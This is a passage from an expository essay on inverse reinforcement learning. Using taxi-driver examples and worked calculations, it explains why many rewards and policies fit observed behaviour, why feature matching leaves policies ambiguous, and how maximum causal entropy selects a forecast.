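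*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit a policy. The same result follows from this formula, which reduces to the expression above when the demonstrator takes every action.

At the roundabout, where there is only one state, the formula gives the same reward for every exit. With more states, the rewards can look as though they describe a definite preference. Take the two taxi ranks with a discount factor of 0.9, and let V be 0 at the station and 10 at the airport:

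| Hour's move | Reward |
|---|---|
| Stay at station | 0 |
| Station to airport | −9 |
| Stay at airport | 1 |
| Airport to station | 10 |

Under these rewards, the driver does equally well whatever they do, even though the table makes it look as if they hate the trip to the airport and love coming back. A driver who starts at the station and stays there gets 0. Going to the airport is worth −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0, whether the driver then stays there or comes straight back.

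The argument used only the fact that the action frequencies were positive, so their exact values do not matter. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point this out for problems with a fixed number of steps. Their bound on how far apart two demonstrators' feasible reward sets can be depends on the demonstrators' policies only through whether one takes an action that the other never takes. A driver who chooses three actions with frequencies of 70%, 20% and 10% therefore has the same feasible rewards as one who chooses them with frequencies of 1%, 1% and 98%. An observer who keeps only the feasible set loses the frequencies needed to predict what the driver will do.

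The same feature makes the inference unstable. Suppose a driver turns right once in a thousand trips. A record of 100 trips has about a 90% chance of containing no right turn. If it contains none, the observer may infer a reward that makes right turns worse by any amount. Once the driver turns right, none of these rewards fits.

An observer learns more from demonstrators who avoid some actions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy is optimal under some reward. A simple example assigns 0 to every action that the policy uses and −1 to every other action. Under this reward, any policy that avoids the same actions is also optimal. If the driver takes the left and middle exits but never the right, the observer can predict that the driver will not go right, but not how often the driver will go left.

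A reward can make a single policy optimal only if that policy is deterministic. If an optimal demonstrator mixes two actions, every other mixture of the two is also optimal, however bad the remaining actions are. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one if every action the demonstrator avoids is strictly worse, but this is true only for a deterministic demonstrator.

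### The objection that ties are rare

One objection is that exact ties almost never happen. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses ties using visit distributions, which record how much discounted time an agent spends in each state. Every visit distribution is optimal for a constant reward, but for any given discount factor, almost every reward has only one optimal visit distribution from each state. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have probability zero if someone draws the reward from a continuous distribution.

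This is because two options tie only if the rewards satisfy a particular equation. For the two taxi ranks, it is R1 = R2, the diagonal at the edge of the feasible set, and a point drawn at random has zero probability of landing exactly on a line. With more states, the line becomes a flat surface, which is still infinitely thin. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that, for a broad class of distributions over rewards, any visit distribution that is strictly best for at least one reward is strictly best for a set of rewards with positive probability. The space of rewards therefore divides into regions, each with its own best visit distribution. Ties occur only on the borders between regions, and all the regions meet at the constant rewards.

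Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, fix the reward and draw the transition probabilities at random instead. They prove that if the reward is a non-constant function of the state, exactly one deterministic policy is optimal in almost every environment. They use this to show that an optimal policy carries n log₂ m bits of information about its environment, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. With ten states and three actions, that is about 16 bits. Their theorem excludes constant rewards, which would invalidate the calculation by making every policy optimal in every environment.

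These theorems are correct, but a forecaster chooses a reward to fit the demonstrator's behaviour rather than drawing one at random. Suppose the forecaster believes that the driver is exactly optimal and has a reward drawn from a continuous distribution. If two exits from a state lead to different places, the forecaster must then assign zero probability to ever seeing the driver take both from that state. If the driver does take both, the forecaster must give up one of those beliefs.

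Giving up the continuous distribution leads back to ties, and with people it is more plausible to give up exact optimality. Gleave and Toyer (2022) write in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that humans often deviate from optimality in complex tasks, and that their recorded paths may not be perfectly optimal for any non-trivial reward. I think the objection is right that a driver's varied choices are poor evidence of indifference. But a forecaster still needs to know how often the driver departs from the best action and in which direction, and the assumption of optimality doesn't determine that either.

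The forecaster could also suppose that the recorded state is incomplete. Perhaps the driver goes left whenever the passenger wants the station, and each choice is the only optimal one given the destination. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* lists unobserved information, habitual plans and memory among the things a model's states may leave out. The tie would disappear if the forecaster could see the destination. Otherwise, the forecaster still has to give each exit a probability, and modelling the driver as optimal given only the recorded state will again produce a tie.

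A small difference in reward breaks the tie but does not fix the forecast. Suppose the left exit gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0.99. "Always left" is now the only optimal policy, with a return of 10. The driver who goes left on 70% of trips has a return of 9.97, only 0.3% less, and the uniform policy has a return of 9.93. The observer could previously have chosen the driver's true frequencies from among the optimal policies, but must now choose "always left", which has infinite log-loss. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) remarks that many policies are approximately optimal for a fixed reward, and Ziebart and colleagues noted in an early abstract that noise can often leave no single policy significantly better than all the others. Near-ties cause a forecaster much the same trouble as exact ties, and their probability is not zero.

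### Ties from symmetry and simple rewards

Exact ties also arise without any randomness in the demonstrator. Take a grid of four squares by four, where a driver starts in the bottom left corner and each move costs 1 until the driver reaches the top right. The shortest route takes three moves to the right and three up, in any order, so there are

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

equally short paths. In nine of the squares, moving right and moving up are both optimal. This gives nine free probabilities and 2⁹, or 512, deterministic policies that are optimal from every square. A grid of ten by ten has 48,620 shortest paths.

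Drawing a separate random penalty for every square would leave a single best path. An observer could do this on purpose, with penalties too small for any driver to notice. But the observer would then predict one path with certainty when only random numbers had set it apart from the others.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, as it usually is in practice, paths with the same feature totals tie under every choice of weights. In the grid, the only feature is the number of moves, so all 20 shortest paths tie whatever negative weight the analyst draws. The theorem about random rewards does not apply because the rewards of different squares cannot vary separately. More features would break some of the ties, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that real road networks contain enormous numbers of overlapping paths, and a short list of features can easily give many of them the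 same totals.

The result of Harwood and colleagues also does not cover the grid. On a map where every move succeeds, the transition probabilities are all 0 or 1. Environments with any transition probability of exactly zero have zero volume in the space that Harwood and colleagues draw from, so a result about almost all environments does not cover such maps.

Some choices tie whatever state rewards are drawn. Suppose two roads lead from the station to the airport, both take an hour, and the reward depends only on which rank the driver is at. The roads then tie under every reward. This is consistent with *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, because its theorem is about visit distributions and both roads lead to the same one. The theorem therefore doesn't help a forecaster predict which road the driver will take.

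Xu and colleagues, who study how far ahead an algorithm should plan when it infers rewards from little data, rule out some ties by assumption. They count the policies that can be optimal, but only for rewards under which exactly one action in each state has the highest immediate reward. This condition excludes constant rewards but not every tie. The first taxi example meets it and still has a tie at the station.

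### A constant reward when the agent can stop

The grid's cost of 1 per move looks like a constant reward, yet it does not make every policy optimal. A driver who wanders does worse than one who goes straight to the destination. The difference is that the trip ends, and the driver's choices affect when. A reward of c for each of n steps is worth

c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

With c = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted reward is 1 for a single step, 4.1 for five steps and 10 for a trip that never ends. A driver who receives a positive reward for each step should therefore keep going forever, and one who receives a negative reward should finish as soon as possible. Trip length makes no difference only when the reward is zero. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards written by language models, warns that a bonus for each step can favour longer paths or a delayed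 ending.

Skalse and colleagues represent the end of a task as a terminal state that the agent never leaves and that gives no reward. A reward of 1 per step until the end is therefore not constant, because it drops to 0 in the terminal state. They also require the shaping potential to be zero there, so adding a constant to every step before the end no longer counts as potential shaping. If the task's length is fixed regardless of what the agent does, giving the same reward at every step before the end gives every policy the same total reward.

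The option to stop can identify the reward exactly without helping the forecast. Suppose the taxi driver can go home at any hour, which ends the shift and gives zero reward, and that at each rank the driver sometimes takes each available action, including going home. If the driver is exactly optimal, carrying on must be worth the same as going home, so V is zero at both ranks. The formula for the reward then gives zero for every action. This is the only reward that fits, so scale and shaping leave no ambiguity, but every policy is optimal under it.

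### States the agent never reaches

A policy can be optimal from one starting point even if it prescribes bad actions in states it never reaches from there, because those actions don't affect its return. On the four-by-four grid, a driver on a shortest path from the starting corner passes through six of the 15 squares other than the destination. If the driver always starts from that corner and follows the same path, the policy can prescribe anything in the other nine squares, including driving away from the destination, and still be optimal from that corner.

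This freedom makes it risky to average forecasts. Grand-Clément gives an example that works like a road map. From the start, a left turn leads to junction A and a right turn to junction B. The driver then reaches the destination by turning left at A or right at B, and the other turn at either junction leads to a dead end. "Always left" and "always right" both reach the destination, so both are optimal from the start. Averaging them junction by junction gives a driver who tosses a coin at every turn and ends up in a dead end half the time. The set of policies that are optimal from one start is therefore not always convex, unlike the set of policies that are optimal from every state. Averaging the probabilities of whole paths avoids the problem here, because it gives each successful route a probability of one half.

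The reward is also more ambiguous when the demonstrator leaves some states unvisited. Amin and Singh count a reward as fitting a recorded path if the reward fits at least one complete policy that agrees with the path in the states the path visits. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in unvisited states can then vary greatly. The main restriction is that if an unvisited state becomes very valuable, the moves leading to it must have rewards low enough that the demonstrator would still stay away. A driver who is never seen at the hospital might therefore hate waiting there, or might love it but dislike the trip too much to go. If a passenger paid the driver to go there one day, the two rewards would lead to opposite predictions about whether the driver would stay.

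A demonstrator who takes every action with positive probability eventually reaches every state that any policy could reach from the same start. The observer then has data for all of those states, but if we assume the demonstrator is exactly optimal, every action in them must still be equally good.

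## Matching average behaviour still leaves many policies

An observer can drop the assumption that every recorded choice was optimal and ask only for a policy that behaves like the demonstrator on average. Abbeel and Ng take this approach, assuming that the demonstrator is trying, perhaps without success, to maximise a weighted sum of known features. They look for a policy with the same feature expectations as the demonstrator.

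### Equal averages guarantee equal reward

Let φ(s) be the list of features in state s and w the demonstrator's unknown weights, so that the reward in state s is w·φ(s). The feature expectations of a policy π are

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The expected return of π is the same sum with each φ multiplied by w. The weights are constant along the path, so they move outside the expectation, leaving w·μ(π). If a learner's policy has the same feature expectations as the demonstrator, μ_E, both have an expected return of w·μ_E, whatever the weights are.

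A near match is nearly as good. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, and the distance between μ(π) and μ_E is at most ε, then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

Ziebart and colleagues point out in their taxi paper that matching is necessary as well as sufficient. If two policies differ in their average number of left turns, a demonstrator who cared only about left turns would get a different reward from each.

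Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with a randomly chosen policy. It finds the weights, up to a fixed size, under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes an optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator a margin of more than ε. A person can then pick an acceptable policy from the collection, or the algorithm can mix the policies so that their average comes as close as possible to μ_E. Mixing means choosing one policy from the collection at random before the trip and following it throughout.

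### Three routes with an average of 1.5 miles

Suppose a driver can reach the airport by a route of 1, 2 or 3 miles. The only feature is miles, and the driver's trips average 1.5 miles. A matching policy takes the three routes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ that satisfy

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1 and p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ = 1.5.

With two equations and three unknowns, one probability remains free:

p₁ = ½ + p₃, p₂ = ½ − 2p₃, with p₃ anywhere from 0 to ¼.

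This range runs from (½, ½, 0), where the driver splits trips evenly between the two shorter routes, to (¾, 0, ¼), where the driver never takes the middle route. Infinitely many distributions lie between them, and all have an average of exactly 1.5 miles.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can return either extreme, depending on its random starting policy. If the first policy is "always 2 miles", the demonstrator's trips are shorter, so the algorithm puts a negative weight on miles and adds "always 1 mile". The demonstrator's average now lies between those of the two policies, so no weight gives the demonstrator a higher reward than both, and the algorithm stops. An even mix of the two matches the demonstrator's average and gives (½, ½, 0). If the first policy is "always 3 miles", the algorithm again adds "always 1 mile", but matching the average now takes three parts of the short route to one of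 the long, which gives (¾, 0, ¼).

### Exact optimality fits the average only when all routes tie

Let the reward be w per mile. If w is negative, only the 1-mile route is optimal, and if w is positive, only the 3-mile route is. An optimal policy can therefore average 1.5 miles only if w is zero, but then every route and every mixture of routes is optimal, including mixtures that average 2.8 miles.

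*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still describes the task as finding weights for which an optimal policy has the same feature expectations as the demonstrator. For the three routes, only a weight of zero meets this description.

The same thing happens with more features. Mixing two policies averages their feature expectations, so the achievable feature expectations form a convex set. An optimal policy for non-zero weights has feature expectations on the boundary of this set, as far as possible in the direction of the weights. (This assumes that no weighted sum of the features, with non-zero weights, has the same expected value under every policy.) If the demonstrator's feature expectations lie in the interior, some other policy earns more for any non-zero weights, so the demonstrator is not optimal for any of them. Many mixtures of policies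 still match the demonstrator's feature expectations.

Ziebart and colleagues described this situation in 2010, when they called feature matching "fundamentally ill-posed". They wrote that usually no truly optimal policy achieves the observed counts, but many stochastic policies do. This depends on the demonstrator, because a perfectly optimal driver's averages would be on the edge, but a few wasteful turns are enough to move them inside. Ziebart and colleagues produced such a case with a simulated helicopter. They recorded five runs of 100 time steps each, adding noise to the actions of a controller designed for hovering. No cost function had an optimal path that matched the recorded features.

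An average on the edge sometimes, but not always, leaves only one matching policy. A driver whose trips average exactly 1 mile must always take the 1-mile route, so only one policy matches. But on the four-by-four grid, every mixture of the 20 shortest paths is optimal and matches a driver who takes shortest paths.

### Equal reward is not equal prediction

Someone who wants a taxi that does as well as the driver can use any of the matching policies, because each averages 1.5 miles per trip. A forecaster has to choose among them, because they give different probabilities to what the driver will do next. The table shows the average log-loss of four matching policies for two possible drivers. Driver A takes the routes with probabilities (½, ½, 0), and driver B with probabilities (¾, 0, ¼).

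| Forecast for 1, 2 and 3 miles | Average miles | Log-loss for driver A | Log-loss for driver B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½, ½, 0 | 1.5 | 0.69 | infinite |
| ⅝, ¼, ⅛ | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ | 1.5 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| ¾, 0, ¼ | 1.5 | infinite | 0.56 |

The average mileage implies that the driver takes the shortest route on between 50% and 75% of trips and the longest on no more than 25%. But a forecast that matches this average can still be poor. For driver A, the third forecast has a loss of ln 3, the same as a uniform forecast, which ignores the mileage data.

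The taxi paper gives another reason not to pick a match arbitrarily: the match may show a preference among paths that their features do not imply. For example, the forecast (¾, 0, ¼) favours both the 1-mile and the 3-mile route over the one in between, but no weight on miles could make a driver prefer both. Ziebart and colleagues instead chose the most random distribution that matches.

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, say that the learned policy "can be very different from the expert's policy". They assume that the weights are positive and ask only for a policy at least as good as the demonstrator's. In one of their highway simulations, the demonstrator never hit another car but drove slowly and off the road. Two algorithms with the same theoretical guarantee learned from this driver, and both scored 5 for avoiding collisions, the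 same as the demonstrator. The researchers then scored all three policies under random weights on collisions, speed and staying on the road. The demonstrator averaged 6.32, and the two learned policies 7.26 and 8.76. All three policies were equally good by the demonstrator's own standard, but they produced different driving. The learned policies would therefore be wrong as predictions of the demonstrator's behaviour, even though they would be improvements for someone who wanted a better driver.

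Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment shows a smaller gap of the same kind. One of them drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and they selected a learned policy for each style by inspection. In the "nasty" style, which meant hitting as many cars as possible, the driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and 47% in the right lane, while the learned policy spent 32% and 58%. Abbeel and Ng judged that the policy had reproduced the style qualitatively, which is a fair test of imitation. But as a forecast of how often the driver used each lane, it was off by more than ten percentage points for both lanes.

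Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, aimed instead to recover the demonstrator's policy. They looked for a reward whose policy comes as close as possible to the observed action frequencies, giving more weight to states the demonstrator visits often. They converted rewards into action probabilities with the same exponential rule as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, so their forecasts depend on that rule as well as on the data.

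### Would more features settle it?

Measuring more features narrows the choice. Suppose the 2-mile route crosses a toll bridge and the observer also records tolls. The average number of tolls per trip is p₂, so an average of 0.3 leaves only one match, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

The toll also matters to someone who only wants equal reward, because matching guarantees equal reward only when the reward depends on the measured features. If the driver hates tolls and the observer does not record them, the driver pays a toll on half the trips under (½, ½, 0) and on none under (¾, 0, ¼). *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) studies a teacher whose pupil sees too few features. In one of its examples, the pupil could match the teacher's demonstration with either of two policies, and the teacher cannot control which one the pupil learns. Demonstrating the best policy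 is risky because the other policy that matches it earns very little. The teacher can guarantee a better result by demonstrating a slightly worse policy whose alternative match does not earn as little.

At the extreme, the observer can use a separate feature for every pair of state and action. The feature expectations are then the expected discounted numbers of times ρ(s, a) that the demonstrator takes each action in each state, and the policy follows by division:

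π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, b),

where the sum runs over all actions b in that state. If the counts at the station are 3.5 for leaving and 1.5 for staying, the driver leaves with probability 0.7. Syed and colleagues prove that these counts determine the policy. In a state the driver never visits, though, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the result holds only for visited states.

The result also assumes that the policy depends only on the current state, so the counts may not reflect a driver's habits. A driver who tosses a coin once to choose between two roads, then always takes the chosen road, has the same expected counts as one who tosses it every morning. Syed and colleagues use this equivalence to replace a mixed policy with one that depends only on the state and earns the same reward.

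If each state-action pair has its own feature, matching an observed record means matching how often each pair occurs in it. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, call such exact matching "not practically useful". In a large environment, most pairs never appear in a finite record, so a policy that matches the record exactly must give them zero probability. Its forecast then has an infinite loss the first time the driver does something new.

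Having fewer features lets an observer learn from less data. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions with one feature each. Their algorithm came close to the demonstrator's reward after only a few recorded paths. A method that copied the demonstrator in squares it had seen and moved at random elsewhere needed far more. They also prove that

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

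recorded paths are enough to come within ε of the demonstrator's reward with probability at least 1 − δ, where k is the number of features. One feature for each square and each of the four moves would raise k from 64 to 65,536. With δ at 5%, the formula then asks for about 1,900 times as many paths. The true requirement may be much lower, since the formula gives a number that is sufficient rather than necessary.

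Matching counts can be worse than counting choices state by state. *ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that two well-known matching methods can miss the demonstrator's policy even when the data contain the right action for every state. This happens when the data do not show how often the demonstrator visits each state.

In a taxi version of their example, a driver starts at the station and always stays there. Staying is certain to succeed, the discount factor is 0.9, and nobody can drive back from the airport. To teach a newcomer, the driver demonstrates one hour's work at each rank. Discounted visits must add up to 10, so the record implies 5 at each rank, while the driver's real policy gives 10 at the station and none at the airport. A policy that leaves the station with probability 1/11 each hour has expected counts of 5 for staying at the station, 0.5 for leaving and 4.5 for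 the airport. The largest gap between these counts and the record is 0.5, and no other policy has a smaller one. The forecast therefore gives the driver a 9% chance of leaving the station each hour, though the driver never leaves. Counting the driver's choices at the station would have correctly predicted that the driver always stays.

Counting past trips, however, cannot predict how many drivers will take a new road. If the city builds a fourth route of 1.2 miles, the features for the three old routes do not describe it, and the old record contains no trips on it. A weight on miles would apply to the new route. But an optimal driver could average 1.5 miles on the old routes only if that weight were zero. A weight of zero makes the new route exactly as good as the others, so its share of the trips is undetermined.

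## Choosing the most random policy that fits

Infinitely many policies can match a driver's average mileage, so a forecaster needs another criterion for choosing one. In their taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues chose the most random policy that matched. Two years later they extended this approach to choices with uncertain outcomes, and Gleave and Toyer call that version the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

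Entropy measures how random a distribution is. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Entropy is the expected log-loss of a forecaster who forecasts the true probabilities. It is zero when one option is certain and highest when all options are equally likely. For three options, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10. Under the maximum entropy principle, we choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that agree with the known facts. For example, if we know only the mean and variance, we choose the normal distribution.

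### One answer for the three routes

The driver who averages 1.5 miles takes the routes of 1, 2 and 3 miles with probabilities p₁ = ½ + p₃, p₂ = ½ − 2p₃ and p₃, where p₃ can be anything from 0 to ¼. The entropy is 0.693 at the lower end of this range and 0.562 at the upper end, with a peak in between. As p₃ increases, the entropy changes at the rate 2 ln p₂ − ln p₁ − ln p₃. At the peak this rate is zero, which means that

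p₂/p₁ = p₃/p₂.

Each extra mile therefore multiplies the probability by the same factor, x. Putting p₂ = xp₁ and p₃ = x²p₁ into the condition on the average gives 3x² + x − 1 = 0, so x is about 0.434.

| Route | Probability | Log-loss if the driver takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mile | 0.616 | 0.484 |
| 2 miles | 0.268 | 1.318 |
| 3 miles | 0.116 | 2.152 |

The entropy of this distribution is 0.901. Another way to write the probabilities is

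p(route) = exp(−0.834 × miles) / Z,

where −0.834 is ln x and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The −0.834 plays the part of a reward per mile. With more features the solution has the same shape, with one weight for each feature. Two paths with equal total reward then have equal probability, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

For an exactly optimal driver, the weight on miles had to be zero, and the share of trips on a new 1.2-mile route was undetermined. With a weight of −0.834, the new route gets about 34% of trips, if the weight stays the same when the route is added and the route counts as one more option.

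### The same expected loss for every driver who fits

The last column of the table rises by 0.834 for each mile, so the log-loss of this forecast is 0.834 × miles − 0.350. Its expected value depends only on the average number of miles. For any driver who averages 1.5, it is

0.834 × 1.5 − 0.350 = 0.901.

The forecaster's loss is the same whether the driver splits trips evenly between the two shorter routes or takes the shortest route three times out of four and the longest otherwise. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, call a forecast with this property an "equalizer rule".

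No other forecast can guarantee an expected loss as low as 0.901. The driver may take the routes with probabilities 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, which also average 1.5 miles. Forecasting exactly those probabilities then gives the lowest expected loss, 0.901, so every other forecast does worse against this driver. The forecast (⅝, ¼, ⅛) comes close, but its expected loss is 0.93 if the driver splits trips evenly between the two shorter routes.

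Grünwald and Dawid prove this for fixed averages in general and trace the result back at least to work by Topsøe in 1979. They describe it as a game in which a forecaster picks probabilities, an opponent picks any distribution with the fixed averages, and the forecaster incurs the expected log-loss. The maximum entropy distribution is the best choice for both players. For the forecaster, it minimises the worst-case expected log-loss.

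### Causal entropy

A trip is a series of choices, and the driver learns things along the way, such as whether a road is jammed. To handle this, Ziebart and colleagues used causal entropy, which measures the randomness of each action given only what the agent knew when taking it. With discounting, it is

H(π) = E[−ln π(a₀ | s₀) − γ ln π(a₁ | s₁) − γ² ln π(a₂ | s₂) − …].

The forecaster, who must know the transition probabilities, then solves the problem

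maximise H(π) subject to μ(π) = μ_E,

where μ(π) and μ_E are the feature expectations of the policy and of the demonstrator. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each feature. If θ is the list of these multipliers, the solution satisfies

Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The first two lines are the soft Bellman recursion. They differ from the ordinary equations for an optimal policy only in V, where the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the largest Q. This "soft maximum" is always a little above the true maximum. If two actions both have a Q of 1, V is 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69, because it includes the entropy of the choice as well as the reward. The multipliers appear where reward weights would, which is why Gleave and Toyer consider it "(somewhat) justified" to interpret them as a reward.

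Causal entropy lets a forecast depend on everything that has happened so far. But if the features and transitions involve only the current state and action, the forecast of the next action depends only on the current state. Heim (2019), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of ships that pass through the same channel on the way to port. Ships from the east then turn northeast and ships from the west turn northwest, but the forecast can't reflect this difference unless the state records where each ship came from.

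### Backward pass, forward pass, gradient

A driver starts at the station and makes two hourly decisions, each time either staying to work or driving empty to the other rank. The only feature is the number of hours worked at the airport, which averages 0.7 in the record, and there is no discounting. To work at the airport, the driver must drive there in the first hour and stay in the second.

The backward pass starts from the last decision, here with a trial weight of 1. At the airport, staying is worth 1 and leaving 0, so V is ln(e + 1), or 1.31, and the driver stays with probability 0.73. At the station, neither action brings any airport work, so V is ln 2, or 0.69, and each action has probability 0.5. One hour earlier, leaving the station is therefore worth 1.31 and staying 0.69, so the driver leaves with probability 0.65.

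The forward pass starts from the first hour and computes how often the driver reaches each state. The driver is at the airport for the second hour with probability 0.65 and works there with probability 0.65 × 0.73, or about 0.475. The gradient, which gives the direction to change the weight, is the observed feature average minus the predicted one. Here it is 0.7 − 0.475 = 0.225, so the weight should go up. The two passes then run again with the new weight.

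| Weight | Leaves station in hour 1 | Stays at airport in hour 2 | Predicted hours | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.475 | 0.225 |
| 1.95 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.70 | 0 |

The search ends at a weight of ln 7, or about 1.95. Larger problems need more work per step, because both passes cover every state and action. In Heim's example of ships on a grid of 100 by 100 positions with four directions, each pass covers 40,000 state-action pairs every time the weights change.

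At the station in the second hour, the model gives each action a probability of one half whatever the weight, because nothing the driver does there affects the feature. Weights learned elsewhere also apply in states missing from the record, so Heim is too general in expecting equal probabilities in all of them. For example, if a driver avoids long roads but has never been seen at the hospital, the model will still predict that the driver takes a short road out of it.

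The same search also finds the weights that make the recorded actions most probable, as long as the record reflects the true transition probabilities. Gleave and Toyer show that with a discount factor below 1, the search instead maximises a modified likelihood in which later actions count for less. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that the gap in expected log-loss between the fitted policy and the best one that any weights could give shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded paths. Four times as many paths therefore cut the gap to about a quarter, compared with a half under earlier guarantees.

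### Why the entropy has to be causal

Suppose a driver can take a sure fare worth 1 or wait for a customer who pays 5 but turns up only 10% of the time. If the customer does not come, the driver gets nothing. Waiting is worth 0.5 on average, so with a weight of 1 on pay the causal model gives it the probability

e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^1) = 0.378.

In their taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues had used an approximation based on whole paths. It weights each path by the exponential of its reward, times the probability of the chance events along it. The two paths that begin with waiting have a combined weight of 0.1e⁵ + 0.9e⁰, or 15.74, while the sure fare has a weight of e, or 2.72. The probability of waiting is therefore

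15.74 / (15.74 + 2.72) = 0.853.

This is so high because the approximation treats chance outcomes as if the driver could choose them. The lucky path has a reward of 5, and its 10% probability lowers its score by only ln 10, or 2.3. That leaves 2.7, which is still higher than the sure fare's score. If the same weights are read as path probabilities, the driver collects the reward of 5 on 80% of occasions, though no policy could achieve this on more than 10%.

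Bad luck, on the other hand, barely changes the path-based probability. If the driver loses 100 when the customer fails to come, waiting is worth −89.5 on average, and the probability of waiting is almost zero under the causal model. The path-based probability only falls from 0.853 to 0.845. Gleave and Toyer make the same point with a risky shortcut that has a 50% chance of a reward of −100.

Ziebart and colleagues had assumed that random transitions have a limited effect on behaviour. The assumption did not affect their study, because they modelled a road network in which every turn succeeds. When no transitions are random and there is no discounting, the two methods agree. In the two-hour example, the path with an hour's work at the airport has a weight of 7 and the other three paths each have a weight of 1, so the driver works there with probability 7/10, as before.

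Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the original argument for random transitions heuristic and replace it with an exact one. They show that the path-based model is the distribution over paths that stays closest to the transition probabilities while matching the features. This is a weakness for prediction, because the closest distribution can still depart from those probabilities. In the example, the model predicts that the customer turns up 94% of the times the driver waits.

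Even with the true odds, ordinary entropy would distort the forecast, because the entropy of a whole path includes the randomness of events as well as that of the driver's choices. The customer's arrival has an entropy of 0.325, which would count as a bonus for waiting and raise the probability of waiting from 0.378 to 0.456.

Conditional entropy, another standard measure, uses too much information because it measures the uncertainty about the actions given all the states, including later ones. At the two taxi ranks, we can tell what the driver did in one hour from where the driver is in the next. Every action but the last therefore has zero conditional entropy under any policy, so maximising conditional entropy would hardly narrow the choice of policy.

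Ziebart and colleagues also extended the worst-case theorem to sequences. The forecaster knows the transition probabilities and predicts each action from what has already happened. The forecast with maximum causal entropy has the smallest worst-case log-loss over the behaviours that match the features. They note that maximising joint or conditional entropy does not give this guarantee. Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), sums up the method as matching measures of purposeful behaviour while "otherwise being as uncertain as possible".

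### When there is only one solution

At most one distribution over the three routes can have the highest entropy among those that match the average. If two different distributions tied, an equal mixture of them would also match the average, and it would have higher entropy than either because entropy is strictly concave.

With sequences, this argument fails if we average the policies themselves. In the two-hour example, one matching driver leaves the station with probability 0.7 and then always stays at the airport. Another always leaves the station and then stays at the airport with probability 0.7. Averaging the two policies gives 0.85 for each probability, and their product is about 0.72 instead of 0.7. The argument works if we average the expected visit counts instead. This gives 0.85 arrivals at the airport and 0.7 hours of work there, so the driver stays with probability 0.7/0.85, or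 about 0.82.

*Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) uses this change of variables to turn a non-convex problem into a convex one. Causal entropy is concave in the visit counts. If two policies with the same starting point have different counts, they act differently in some state that both visit, and averaging the counts then raises the entropy. Only one set of counts therefore has the highest entropy. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) notes that maximising the entropy of whole paths, by contrast, is a non-convex problem even in an ordinary Markov decision process.

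A solution exists only if some policy can match the observed averages, and luck in a small record can prevent that. Suppose the driver chooses 100 times between the sure fare and waiting, and waits 38 times. The customer turns up 8 times, about twice as often as expected. The driver's average pay is then 1.02, but no policy has an expected pay above 1. Following the gradient therefore keeps raising the weight, and the forecast moves towards the driver never waiting.

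To correct this, Ziebart and colleagues suggest calculating the demonstrator's averages from the known transition probabilities as well. Counting each wait as its expected pay of 0.5 lowers the average to 0.81, and a weight of 0.98 then reproduces the 38% exactly. Fitting the choices by maximum likelihood gives the same weight here. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the two methods can differ when data are limited and transitions are random, and that maximum likelihood may then not be a convex problem.

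If a driver averages exactly 1 mile, only one policy fits, but no finite weight produces it because the exponential formula always gives the longer routes some probability. Allowing the average to be off by 0.01 mile gives a finite weight of about −4.6, and the shortest route then has a probability of 99%.

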